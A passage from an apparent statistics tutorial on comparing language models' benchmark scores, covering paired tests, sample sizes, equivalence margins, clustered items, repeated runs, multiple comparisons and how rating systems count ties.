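Wang's rule of thumb narrows this range. In more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired variance was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. This is about half the variance for two separate samples. For two models near 88%, the rule gives a discordance rate of about 10.6%, more than twice the rate assumed for A and B.

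Closely related models often disagree less than Wang's rule predicts. Across Singh's 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, the median discordance rate was 12.0%, and half of the rates were between 6.4% and 22.5%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the originals' median accuracy was 37.3%. Wang's rule predicts a discordance rate of about 23% at that accuracy, but the actual median was 4.8%. At the overall median of 12.0%, detecting a one-point loss in accuracy from compression takes about 9,400 items.

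A pilot study may give a better estimate, although a small pilot is not very precise. If 10 of 200 pilot items are discordant, the 95% interval for p_d runs from about 2.4% to 9.0%, and the required number of items varies almost fourfold across it. Planning for a value near the top of the interval is safer. δ should be the smallest lead that would matter for the decision, not the lead observed in the pilot, which could easily be several times too large or even have the wrong sign.

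### Errors with sample-size calculators

Many calculators are designed for separate samples, and adapting their output to paired data can halve the answer. In Kotawala's example, the two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, the correlation between their results is 0.30, and the correct number is 1,028 items. A common shortcut multiplies the number for separate samples by one minus the correlation. This works if we start from the right number, about 1,470 items per model.

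Kotawala reports that Cohen's 1988 textbook formula, the program G*Power and the R package pwr all give 736 instead. Multiplying by 0.70 gives 515, and a study of that size would have about 51% power instead of 80%. The Python library statsmodels gives 1,471, which the same multiplication reduces to 1,030.

The figure of 736 leaves out the variation in one of the two scores, so it suits a comparison between one model and a fixed target but is too small for comparing two models, even on separate samples. The problem may therefore lie in how Kotawala set up or read the three calculations rather than in the tools' two-sample methods. A calculator made for McNemar's test avoids the conversion. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* lists sample sizes from two such methods in G*Power, one approximate and one exact.

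### Are existing benchmarks large enough?

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, calculated statistical power from one model's expected lead over the other and the share of items on which the two agree. For the 1,821 items of SST-2, a then-popular test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, they estimated a minimum detectable effect of 1.02 points. Papers that claimed a new record on SST-2 had reported an average improvement of 0.57 points.

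Kotawala uses a resolution ratio, q = N/N*, where N is the number of items in the benchmark and N* is the number needed to detect a lead as large as the observed one with 80% power. Kotawala calls a comparison resolved if q is at least 1. Of 40 comparisons from the Open LLM Leaderboard, covering five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, 11 were unresolved. These were all seven leads of two points or less and four of the ten leads between two and five points. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the top ten were unresolved. These counts assume independent items and do not correct for testing many pairs or for repeated checks as results come in.

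Those models are now old, but Kotawala also tested four commercially hosted models in May 2026. There, 1,350 MMLU-Pro questions were enough to resolve two of the three neighbouring pairs, but not the 2.8-point gap between Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2.

An unresolved pair can still show a statistically significant difference. A ratio of 1 corresponds to a z of 2.80, or a p-value of about 0.005, which is stricter than the usual 0.05 threshold. One of the four unresolved MMLU-Pro pairs split its discordant items 787 to 684, with p = 0.007. Only three of the nine pairs would fail the 0.05 threshold. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair, the ratio holds no information beyond the p-value.

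On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, Gemma-7B led Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points over 10,042 items, winning 295 discordant items and losing 249. The p-value is 0.049 with the asymptotic or mid-p test and 0.054 with the exact test. The mid-p test is the better choice with this many discordant items, and it makes the lead just significant, but it would be unwise to rely on a result this close to the usual 0.05 threshold. The resolution ratio is about one half, and N* is 20,255 items.

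The choice of test also affects how many items a study needs. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items and a true lead set to give 80% power, the asymptotic and mid-p tests reached a median power of 79%, while the exact test reached 76%. A study that uses the exact test therefore needs some extra items to reach the same power.

### A smaller gain with better support

Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, tested ways to help a model answer questions about long videos. The model sees only eight frames of each video. One method chooses the frames by their relevance to the question instead of spacing them evenly, and another adds a transcript of the speech to the prompt. Lin first tried both on 200 questions:

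| Change | Questions gained | Questions lost | Gain | p-value | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a transcript | 10 | 4 | 3.0 points | 0.18 | 5.2 points |
| Choosing frames by relevance | 22 | 15 | 3.5 points | 0.32 | 8.5 points |

The transcript's gain is smaller but better supported, because its 14 discordant questions split more unevenly than the 37 for frame selection. Neither gain is significant, and both mostly disappeared on the full set of 900 questions, which included the first 200. The transcript's gain fell to 0.4 points (45 questions gained, 41 lost), and the gain from frame selection fell to 1.2 points (94 gained, 83 lost).

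Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the 900 to see how often a small test would mislead. In 35.8% of the subsets, the effect of frame selection had the opposite sign from the full set, and only 2.8% of the subsets gave p < 0.05. Reported gains from better frame selection are usually one to five points, well below what 200 questions can reliably detect. A finding of "no significant difference" on a test this small is therefore very weak evidence about whether a method works.

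### Power calculated from the observed lead

A non-significant result should not be blamed on low power if that power was calculated as if the observed lead were the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call this approach fundamentally flawed, because the calculated power follows directly from the p-value. If the observed lead is z standard errors from zero, the calculated power is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable falls below |z| − 1.96. A p-value of 0.05 means that |z| is 1.96, so the calculated power is about 50%. Larger p-values give lower power, so every non-significant result will seem to come from an underpowered test.

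A's observed lead over B gives z = 1.73 and a calculated power of 41%. This equals the power given earlier for a true lead of 1.2 points, because the calculation is the same. The figure is useful before the test if a 1.2-point lead is worth detecting, but afterwards it only restates the p-value of 0.083.

Calculated power also doesn't show how precise the result is. Schmidt, Heimel and Cui (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, compare two medical results that both have a p-value of 0.71 and a calculated power of 7%. One has a 95% interval for relative risk from 0.39 to 1.91, which allows for large benefit or serious harm. The other has an interval from 0.99 to 1.01, which practically rules out both. They recommend looking at the confidence interval instead. For A and B, the calculated power is about 41% whether there are 952 ties or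 52, but the interval for the lead is almost ten times as wide with 52.

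## When do ties show that two models are equal?

A large number of ties can show that any difference in accuracy between two models is too small to matter. It can't show that the models are exactly equal, because some tiny lead will always fit the data.

Researchers often write that two models "perform the same" when a test found no significant difference. This is a weaker finding than ruling out any difference above a stated size. It also doesn't show that the models get the same result on most items, since two models can have equal accuracy but answer different questions correctly. Models A and B do not differ significantly (p = 0.083), and they get the same result on 95.2% of items. Determining whether the gap in their accuracy is small enough to ignore requires another test.

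### The equivalence test

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, known as two one-sided tests:

1. Before seeing the results, fix a margin, the smallest difference in accuracy that would matter. Here we use 2 points.
2. Test the hypothesis that A's true lead is 2 points or more.
3. Test the hypothesis that B's true lead is 2 points or more.
4. If both tests reject at the 0.05 level, conclude that the models are equivalent within 2 points.

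A's observed lead is 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.69. This is 4.6 standard errors from a 2-point lead for B, so we can reject that hypothesis. It is only 1.16 standard errors below a 2-point lead for A (p = 0.12), so we can't reject that one, and the test doesn't show that the models are equivalent.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The level is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail. For A and B, the interval runs from 0.1 to 2.3 points, so they count as equivalent within 3 points but not within 2. Choosing the 3-point margin after seeing this interval would invalidate the test.

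Significance and equivalence are separate questions, so a comparison has four possible outcomes. All four occur in Singh's collection of 1,707 compression comparisons. The totals in the paper imply these counts for a 2-point margin:

| | Significant difference | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Equivalent within 2 points** | 11 | 110 |
| **Equivalence not shown** | 379 | 1,207 |

In 71% of the comparisons, the data show neither a difference nor equivalence, largely because many of the tests were small. Of these, 1,311 are on parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that the collection splits into 57 subjects.

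A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie inside the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four of 12 models, but called the results in the two languages practically equivalent because no difference exceeded 4.8 points and the margin was 10 points. A difference of 4.8 points might well matter to someone choosing a model for Korean users.

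Often the only question is whether a candidate model is much worse than the reference. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the typical case, in which the candidate is cheaper or simpler and so is allowed to be slightly worse. A non-inferiority test is a single one-sided test for this case. The candidate passes if the lower end of the 90% interval for the difference (candidate minus reference) is above minus the margin.

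*MemStrata* (2026), a paper on a memory system for language models, used such a test with a 3-point margin to decide whether other models could replace the system's question-answering model. One replacement got 462 of 500 questions right against the original's 463, and passed. Another got 240 of 269 right against the original's 246, winning 9 discordant questions and losing 15. That difference is not significant (p is about 0.22), but the interval included losses of up to 5.4 points, so the replacement failed.

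### How ties reduce the number of items

Ties make the equivalence test easier to pass because they shrink the standard error of the lead. If the models are equally accurate, the standard error is √(p_d/N), and for 80% power we need

N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × p_d / m²

where m is the margin as a proportion. The first factor is about 8.56. With a discordance rate of 10% and a 2-point margin, N is about 2,140 items, and with a rate of 5% it is half that.

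The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 in the formula for detecting a difference. When the true lead is zero, the test can fail because the observed lead is too far in A's favour or B's. The 20% chance of failure is therefore split into two tails of 10%, and 1.28 is the value that cuts off 10%. Lakens splits it this way, as does Shieh (2016) in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*.

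If the true lead is not zero, failures will usually occur on one side only, so we use 0.84 again and divide by the square of the distance between the true lead and the margin. With p_d at 10%, a true lead of half a point raises the requirement to about 2,750 items, and a lead of one point raises it to about 6,200. If A's true lead over B is 1.2 points, showing that it is below 2 points takes about 4,600 items, well above the 2,610 needed to detect the lead.

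When every item ties, McNemar's test can't be used, because there are no discordant items. *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions* (Tango, 1998) derives an equivalence test that still works, and that includes McNemar's test as the special case with a margin of zero. By Tango's formula, 133 straight ties are enough to show equivalence within 2 points. This is slightly optimistic, because if one model truly led by 2 points, at least 2% of items would be discordant, and the chance of 133 straight ties could be as high as 6.8%. It takes 149 ties to bring this chance below 5%.

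### The audit of compressed models

Compression makes a model cheaper to run, usually by storing its weights with fewer bits, and developers often say it causes "negligible" loss. In an audit published in August 2026, Singh examines how many items such a claim requires and whether published claims had enough.

The audit's formula uses 0.84 where the one above uses 1.28, even though it assumes a true difference of zero. An appendix justifies the 1.645 but not the 0.84. At a 10% discordance rate, the formula gives about 1,550 items instead of 2,140, and a study of that size would have about 60% power, not 80%. The slip also leads Singh to state that detecting a difference takes more items than certifying equivalence at the same margin, when it takes slightly fewer (about 1,950 in this case).

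However, Singh's numbers are correct for a non-inferiority test, which can fail on one side only. That is arguably the better test for compression, since nobody would object if the compressed model turned out more accurate. The table gives both requirements for each benchmark at its median discordance rate, rounded to the nearest ten:

| Benchmark | Median discordance rate | Items to show a loss below 2 points | Items to show equivalence within 2 points |
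|---|---|---|---|
| *Community compressions of 2023 models* | | | |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 4.5% | 700 | 960 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,180 | 1,640 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 7.9% | 1,220 | 1,690 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 9.2% | 1,420 | 1,960 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14.0% | 2,160 | 3,000 |
| *Newer compressions by one company* | | | |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 3.4% | 520 | 720 |
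| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 4.4% | 680 | 940 |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 4.8% | 750 | 1,040 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 5.2% | 800 | 1,110 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 5.3% | 830 | 1,140 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 14.1% | 2,190 | 3,030 |
| **All 1,707 comparisons** | 12.0% | 1,860 | 2,570 |

The difference between the columns can matter in practice. For example, the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set are enough to show that a typical compressed model is not much worse than the original, but too few to show equivalence in both directions.

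In the formula, the number of items required depends only on how often the models disagree, not on the benchmark's difficulty. Singh draws this conclusion from the fact that GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items, but these two benchmarks are a poor illustration. The counts of comparisons show that the MMLU figures come entirely from the older community compressions and the GPQA figures entirely from the newer ones, which alter a model's answers about a third as much. A modern compressed model may therefore need far fewer MMLU items than the table lists. The IFEval and MMLU-Pro rows are based on only eight and five comparisons, respectively.

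The audit then examined 16 claims of little or no loss, taken from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None came with a margin stated in advance or with item-level results for the tasks in question, so strictly speaking none met the standard. Ten gave no figures, and the other six gave a score or percentage measured afterwards.

Five of the 16 could not be assessed numerically. For the other 11, Singh applied a 2-point margin and used discordance rates from similar models in the collection. Ten had enough items. The paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used compression method, had 1,838 items but needed an estimated 2,010. If 1.28 is used instead of 0.84, the ten still have enough, but the GPTQ paper needs about 2,780, or about 1,890 if its discordance rate was at the lower quartile for similar models.

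Most of the evaluations had enough items for an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, but without the item-level results, outsiders cannot check whether they would have passed. The margin is also generous, since claims often rest on differences of a fraction of a point. With a half-point margin, only four of the ten evaluations would have enough items.

### The region of practical equivalence

Bayesian methods replace the margin with a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences small enough to treat as zero. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) summarises the usual rule, proposed by the psychologist John Kruschke. We find the shortest interval that holds 95% of the probability for the true difference. We accept equivalence if the interval lies entirely inside the region, reject equivalence if it lies entirely outside, and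 otherwise remain undecided.

Reporting the probabilities themselves is often more informative. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) gives the probability that the difference between two models falls inside the region of practical equivalence, and the probability that it falls on each side. The region is ±1 point by default, and researchers can change it. *Time for a change* (2016) presents the same three possibilities as one method being better, the two being equivalent, or the other being better.

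With the uniform prior used earlier, there is about a 39% chance that the true difference between A and B is within 1 point and a 61% chance that A leads by more. The chance that the difference is within 2 points is about 87%. With 52 ties instead of 952, the chance that it is within 2 points falls to about 6%, but the probability that A is the better model stays at 96%.

We can also define the region by the probability that one algorithm beats another instead of by the difference in accuracy, as Wainer (2022) does in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*. This makes results comparable across measures, but ties no longer help to show equivalence if we leave them out of that probability. To show that A's win share lies between 45% and 55%, we would need about 860 discordant items even if the true share were exactly half. At A and B's discordance rate, that means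 a benchmark of about 17,800 items.

### Equal scores with different answers

Two models can have the same accuracy because their wins and losses cancel. In Singh's collection, 145 compressed models scored exactly the same as the original on a test, but 128 of them got different items right. In the most extreme case, on 198 geography questions, compression corrected 34 answers and made 34 others wrong. McNemar's test gives p = 1.0, but the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −6.9 to 6.9 percentage points, so identical scores on a test this small do not show that the accuracies are close.

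Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changed answers "flips". Compression usually changed accuracy by no more than 2%, but it often flipped at least 5% of answers, and up to 13.6%. When GPT-4 judged the models' answers, models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. A high flip rate can therefore signal damage that doesn't show in the benchmark score.

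Flips matter to anyone who depends on particular items. If a company has checked a model's answers to its 200 most common customer questions, a replacement with equal accuracy could still turn 15 correct answers into wrong ones, and correct answers to other questions would not make up for that. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of stored outputs and tests that compare successive versions of a model, which both depend on the model's choices staying the same.

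Some items would flip between right and wrong even without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes earlier work that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the model or by changing the software or the batch size. Scoring can matter as much as compression. When Singh changed the evaluation settings for one small, uncompressed model, between 0.84 and 1.59 times as many items flipped as when the model was compressed. A fair test therefore reruns the original model under the same settings and uses its flip rate as the baseline.

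### Who should set the margin?

The people who bear the consequences of the errors should set the margin, because statistics can't determine how large a loss is acceptable. A 2-point loss in accuracy may be trivial for a model that suggests film titles, but it would triple the number of errors for a model that gets 99% of medical doses right.

Medicine has long treated the choice of margin as a substantive question. EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, requires the margin to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds, and states that no single rule can cover all clinical situations. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) similarly advises engineers to base the margin on something like a service agreement or a known level of noise instead of a round number. In the *MemStrata* tests, the product's owner accepted the 3-point margin before grading began.

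Researchers often choose a margin wide enough for their test to have adequate power. Lakens suggests this as a fallback when there is no theoretical or practical basis for a margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points because each model's accuracy on 2,000 items is uncertain by about a point either way, and it advises a smaller margin for users whose errors have serious consequences. But a paired comparison can often support a margin smaller than 2 points. If the models disagree on 2% of those items, the test has 80% power for a margin of about 0.9 points.

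*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) has a more practical basis for its 3-point margin, which is smaller than the 5.2 points gained by moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one. Its main verdicts hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, a narrow range, so a reader who can tolerate a loss of only 2 points can't rely on them.

A developer can't know every user's tolerance, so publishing the interval and the item-level results is more useful than a verdict of "equivalent". Users can then apply their own margins and check the items they depend on. They should also compare each new version with the original model, not only the previous one, because five successive losses of 1.5 points would each fall within a 2-point margin but add up to 7.5 points.

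## What if the items are not independent?

The calculations so far treat the 1,000 questions that A and B answered as independent. If there were ten questions about each of 100 texts, A's lead would be less certain than it would be with 1,000 independent questions. "Effective sample size" here means the sample size corrected for dependence between questions.

### The design effect

We score each item +1, −1 or 0 as before and write ρ for the correlation between the scores of two items from the same group. With m items in each group, the variance of the lead is larger than for independent items by a factor called the design effect:

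design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the m scores in a group. That variance is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times the variance of one score. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and the standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. If ρ is 0.1 for A and B, the design effect is 1.9 and the 1,000 questions have an effective sample size of about 526. The standard error of the lead rises from 0.69 to 0.95 points, and the p-value rises from 0.083 to 0.21.

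The same correlation reduces the effective sample size more when groups are larger. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a design effect of 3.4 for groups of 25 with ρ at 0.1. If the groups differ in size, their average size is a reasonable substitute for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

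When two models are compared, ρ has to be calculated from the differences between their scores, not from either model's own scores. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation between one model's scores within a rule is about 0.9, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. The 95% interval for a score of 75% therefore widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. This wide interval doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that three leading models within one point of each other cannot be separated, though the conclusion may be true. The interval is for a single model's score, and any difficulty a rule poses equally to two models cancels out of the difference between them.

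### Clustered standard errors

Miller gives a standard error that needs no estimate of ρ and allows for groups of any size. We subtract the overall lead from each item's score, add up the results within each group and call the total T. Then

clustered standard error = √(sum of T² over all groups) / n

Miller also calculated clustered standard errors for the scores of individual Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary one, so its 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, it was only 10% larger.

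Anyone who tests models on part of a benchmark can limit the problem by drawing items from many groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) compared ways of choosing 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which produces variants of school mathematics problems from templates. A model's score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws with one problem from each of 100 templates, and by 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The usual 95% interval had about the same width in both cases, but it contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

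### The MMLU-Pro ranking

Kotawala applied the design effect to neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten, using the benchmark's 14 subjects as groups. The average subject has 859 questions, so even a tiny correlation within subjects matters. The fourth-ranked model, calme-2.4-rys-78b, leads Reflection-70B by 6.6 points, but much of the lead comes from particular subjects. For this pair, ρ is 0.036 and the design effect is 31.5, so the 12,032 questions give about as much information as 380 independent ones.

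As before, a pair is resolved if the benchmark has enough items to detect the observed lead with 80% power.

| Ranks | Lead in points | Design effect | Effective sample size | Resolved if items are independent | Resolved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 8,780 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 12,032 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 10,110 | No | No |
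| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 31.5 | 380 | Yes | No |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 6.74 | 1,790 | Yes | No |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 11.5 | 1,050 | No | No |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 12,032 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 1.88 | 6,400 | No | No |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 3.52 | 3,420 | No | No |

The correction raises the number of unresolved pairs from four to six. The z for the fourth-ranked model's lead falls from 14.6 to 2.6, which is still significant at the 0.05 level, even after allowing for having only 14 groups. For ranks 5 and 6, z falls from 4.0 to 1.6, and the lead is no longer significant.

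Fourteen subjects are too few to establish whether five or six pairs are unresolved. When Kotawala resampled the subjects 1,000 times, six pairs were unresolved in 55% of the resamples and five in 45%. Leaving out health, law or psychology also reduced the count to five. Resampling can produce intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals built by resampling whole groups contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and only 53% of the time on a coding benchmark when the tasks came from two software repositories. Qiu got much closer to 95% by estimating ρ from earlier results that covered more groups.

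The number of unresolved pairs also depends on how we define a group. Kotawala found four with random groups, five with each subject split in half, and nine with four bands of difficulty. Splitting the subjects roughly halves m, which is enough to resolve ranks 4 and 5 again, but two halves of a subject such as law are hardly independent. The difficulty bands are a worse choice, because Kotawala built them from the same ten models' results, and a new version of the benchmark would not draw its difficulty levels at random. The figure of nine therefore deserves little weight.

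### When subjects count as a sample

Subjects count as a sample only if we want to generalise to subjects outside the benchmark. A new set of MMLU-Pro questions would cover the same 14 subjects, so differences between subjects add no uncertainty to a claim about that mix, and four unresolved pairs is the better count. If we make a claim about exams in general, we have to allow for other subjects, and six is a better count, although nobody chose the 14 at random. Passages are usually a sample, since a reading test is meant to measure how well a model reads other texts too.

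A design effect can predict variation fairly well and still not apply to a fixed benchmark. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of competition problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each draw took all the problems from 12 of these combinations, the formula predicted 3.14 times the baseline variation, fairly close to the measured 2.87. But when every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the ordinary interval contained the true score 99% of the time. The extra variation had come from changing the mix, which stays the same in a fixed benchmark.

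### When a model disagrees with itself

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose A succeeds on an item with probability P and B with probability Q. Two runs of A disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), and two runs of B with probability 2Q(1 − Q). The probability that A and B disagree is the average of these rates plus (P − Q)². Part of the discordance rate is therefore noise that would remain even if both models had the same chance of success on every item.

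If two runs of the same model disagree on 4% of items, for both A and B, noise accounts for 4.0 of the 4.8 points of discordance. Averaging K answers per item from each model divides the noise part by K. With K = 10, the minimum detectable effect on 1,000 items would fall from 1.9 points to about 1.0.

Miller's example with 198 questions shows how far the gain can go. Each model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Miller's published minimum detectable effects are 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. The table uses the corrected variance:

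| Answers per question from each model | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 points |
| 2 | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 8.1 points |
| 10 | 6.8 points |
| Unlimited | 5.7 points |

The ten answers to an item are grouped, so we can't treat them as ten separate items in McNemar's test. The simplest solution is to average each model's answers on each item and apply the paired standard error to the averages. If new items are no harder to get than extra answers, adding items is better, because it reduces the error from variation between items as well as the error from variation among answers to the same item.

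Wang finds that the answers usually contribute more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of questions is typically less than half the standard error from the answers, so repeating each question helps a good deal. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls the model's randomness, is a poor substitute. Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between items. In one example with true-or-false questions, lowering the temperature removes the answer noise but triples the variance between items, which repetition cannot reduce.

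### What repetition cannot fix

Repeating the same questions cannot show how models would do on different ones. Wang gives the example of two models that each give the same answer whenever a question is repeated, and that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Repeating the test would produce the same two-question lead, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it. Wang criticises the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks for AI agents, because they reflect only the variation between runs.

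Repeated runs are enough if the claim concerns only the questions in the benchmark. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on GSM8K 20 times in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*. In nine of the runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20, always because three closely matched models changed places. Their method needed two runs to establish a leader in 41 of the 45 pairs. They state that these conclusions do not extend to unseen questions.

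The same limit applies to *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which collects answers to competition mathematics problems until the interval for each model's score is narrow enough. It declares a difference only when two intervals do not overlap. This rule is stricter than the usual test and ignores pairing.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

Normal-theory intervals are often too narrow on small benchmarks, with or without a correction for groups. When Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated 100 independent items (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025), the usual 95% interval for one model's score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For grouped items, they recommend a hierarchical model, which gives each group its own success rate and assumes these rates come from a common distribution. It was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every sample size. The simulated data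 followed the hierarchical model's assumptions, which gave it an advantage, but it generally did no worse than the normal interval when they changed the prior.

Hierarchical models pull the estimates for different groups towards each other. This helps when the groups are similar, but *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it can introduce bias when data are scarce.

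In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends the mid-p test and the Bonett–Price interval for paired right-or-wrong results on fewer than 100 independent items. This interval adds one imaginary win for each model before applying a formula based on the normal distribution. If two models tie on every item of a 50-item test, the ordinary interval for the lead has no width, while the Bonett–Price interval runs from −5.3 to 5.3 points. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' method for paired data. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the items, were still too narrow at 100 items.

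### Testing many pairs

Testing many pairs of models produces false positives even when every item is independent. If 40 independent tests each compared two equally good models at the 0.05 level, we would expect two significant results, and the chance of at least one would be 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00125. This raises the z needed for significance from 1.96 to 3.23 and multiplies the number of items needed for 80% power by 2.11. Detecting a 1.2-point difference between A and B then takes about 5,500 items instead of 2,610. Kotawala found that this correction raised the number of unresolved pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard from 11 to 14 of 40.

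A correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison from which a finding might be picked. A company that planned a single comparison in advance needs no correction, but someone looking for any significant gap among ten models should correct for all 45 comparisons. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests share models and items. Arawjo suggests Shaffer's method, which uses the logical links between comparisons, or the Romano–Wolf method, which accounts for their correlation and needs at least 30 items.

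### Checking results as they arrive

Checking a leaderboard repeatedly also produces false positives, because every check is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false result about the ranks in 30% to 51% of runs.

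Their solution measures evidence by the wealth of an imaginary gambler. Suppose the gambler bets a quarter of their wealth on A before every item. The wealth rises by 25% if only A succeeds, falls by 25% if only B does, and stays the same after a tie. If A is no better than B, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%, however often we check. After A's 30 wins and B's 18, the wealth would be about 4.6 times its starting value, well short of 20. The full method averages over several bet sizes and combines the evidence from all pairs of models.

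This protection increases the required number of items about as much as correcting for 40 comparisons does. Using a similar method on MMLU-Pro, Kotawala finds that the number rises by a factor of 2.15. One more pair of models, those ranked 5 and 6, becomes unresolved, although its ordinary p-value is below 0.0001.

Ties leave the gambler's wealth unchanged only if the items are sampled from a larger population. If the claim is about a fixed benchmark and the items come up in random order, Khosravi and Huo adjust the bets to account for the items that remain. Once A is ahead, each tie then raises the wealth slightly, because B has one fewer item on which to catch up.

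## How should rating systems count ties?

The best rule for counting ties depends on what we want the ratings to show. Different rules can produce a rating gap of 21 or 32 points between two models from the same votes. They sometimes reverse the order of two models, but they rarely change which models top a large ranking.

An arena includes more than a hundred models, and many pairs have been compared only a few times or never. It therefore needs one rating per model, estimated from all the votes.

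### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength, π. When A meets B,

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A is 1.2 times as strong as B, A wins 54.5% of their contests. Only the ratio matters, since doubling every strength leaves all the probabilities the same. Arenas usually report strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(π_A / π_B)

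A model with ten times the strength of another is rated 400 points higher, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. Software fits the ratings by searching for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. A model's rating depends on its results against every opponent, so the method can rank two models that have never been compared directly.

In the rating model, the chances that A wins and that B wins add up to 1, so a tie has zero probability. We can recode or drop the ties, or extend the model to include them.

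### Four rules for the same votes

Suppose that an arena collects 1,000 votes on models A and B, of which 360 favour A, 300 favour B and 340 are ties.

The simplest rule is to drop the ties. A then has 360 wins out of 660, so the strength ratio is 360/300 = 1.2 and A leads by 32 points.

Another rule counts each tie as half a win for each model. A's score is then 360 + 170 = 530 out of 1,000, the ratio is 530/470 = 1.13, and the rating lead is 21 points. Chatbot Arena's organisers used this rule in their 2024 paper. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) calls the rule a common heuristic and describes using a model that includes ties as more natural.

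Rao and Kupper proposed such a model in 1967. They assume that a judge perceives a difference in quality, which varies randomly from one contest to the next, and declares a tie if the difference is below a threshold. With a tie parameter c of at least 1, the probabilities are

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + cπ_B)

P(B wins) = π_B / (cπ_A + π_B)

P(tie) = (c² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

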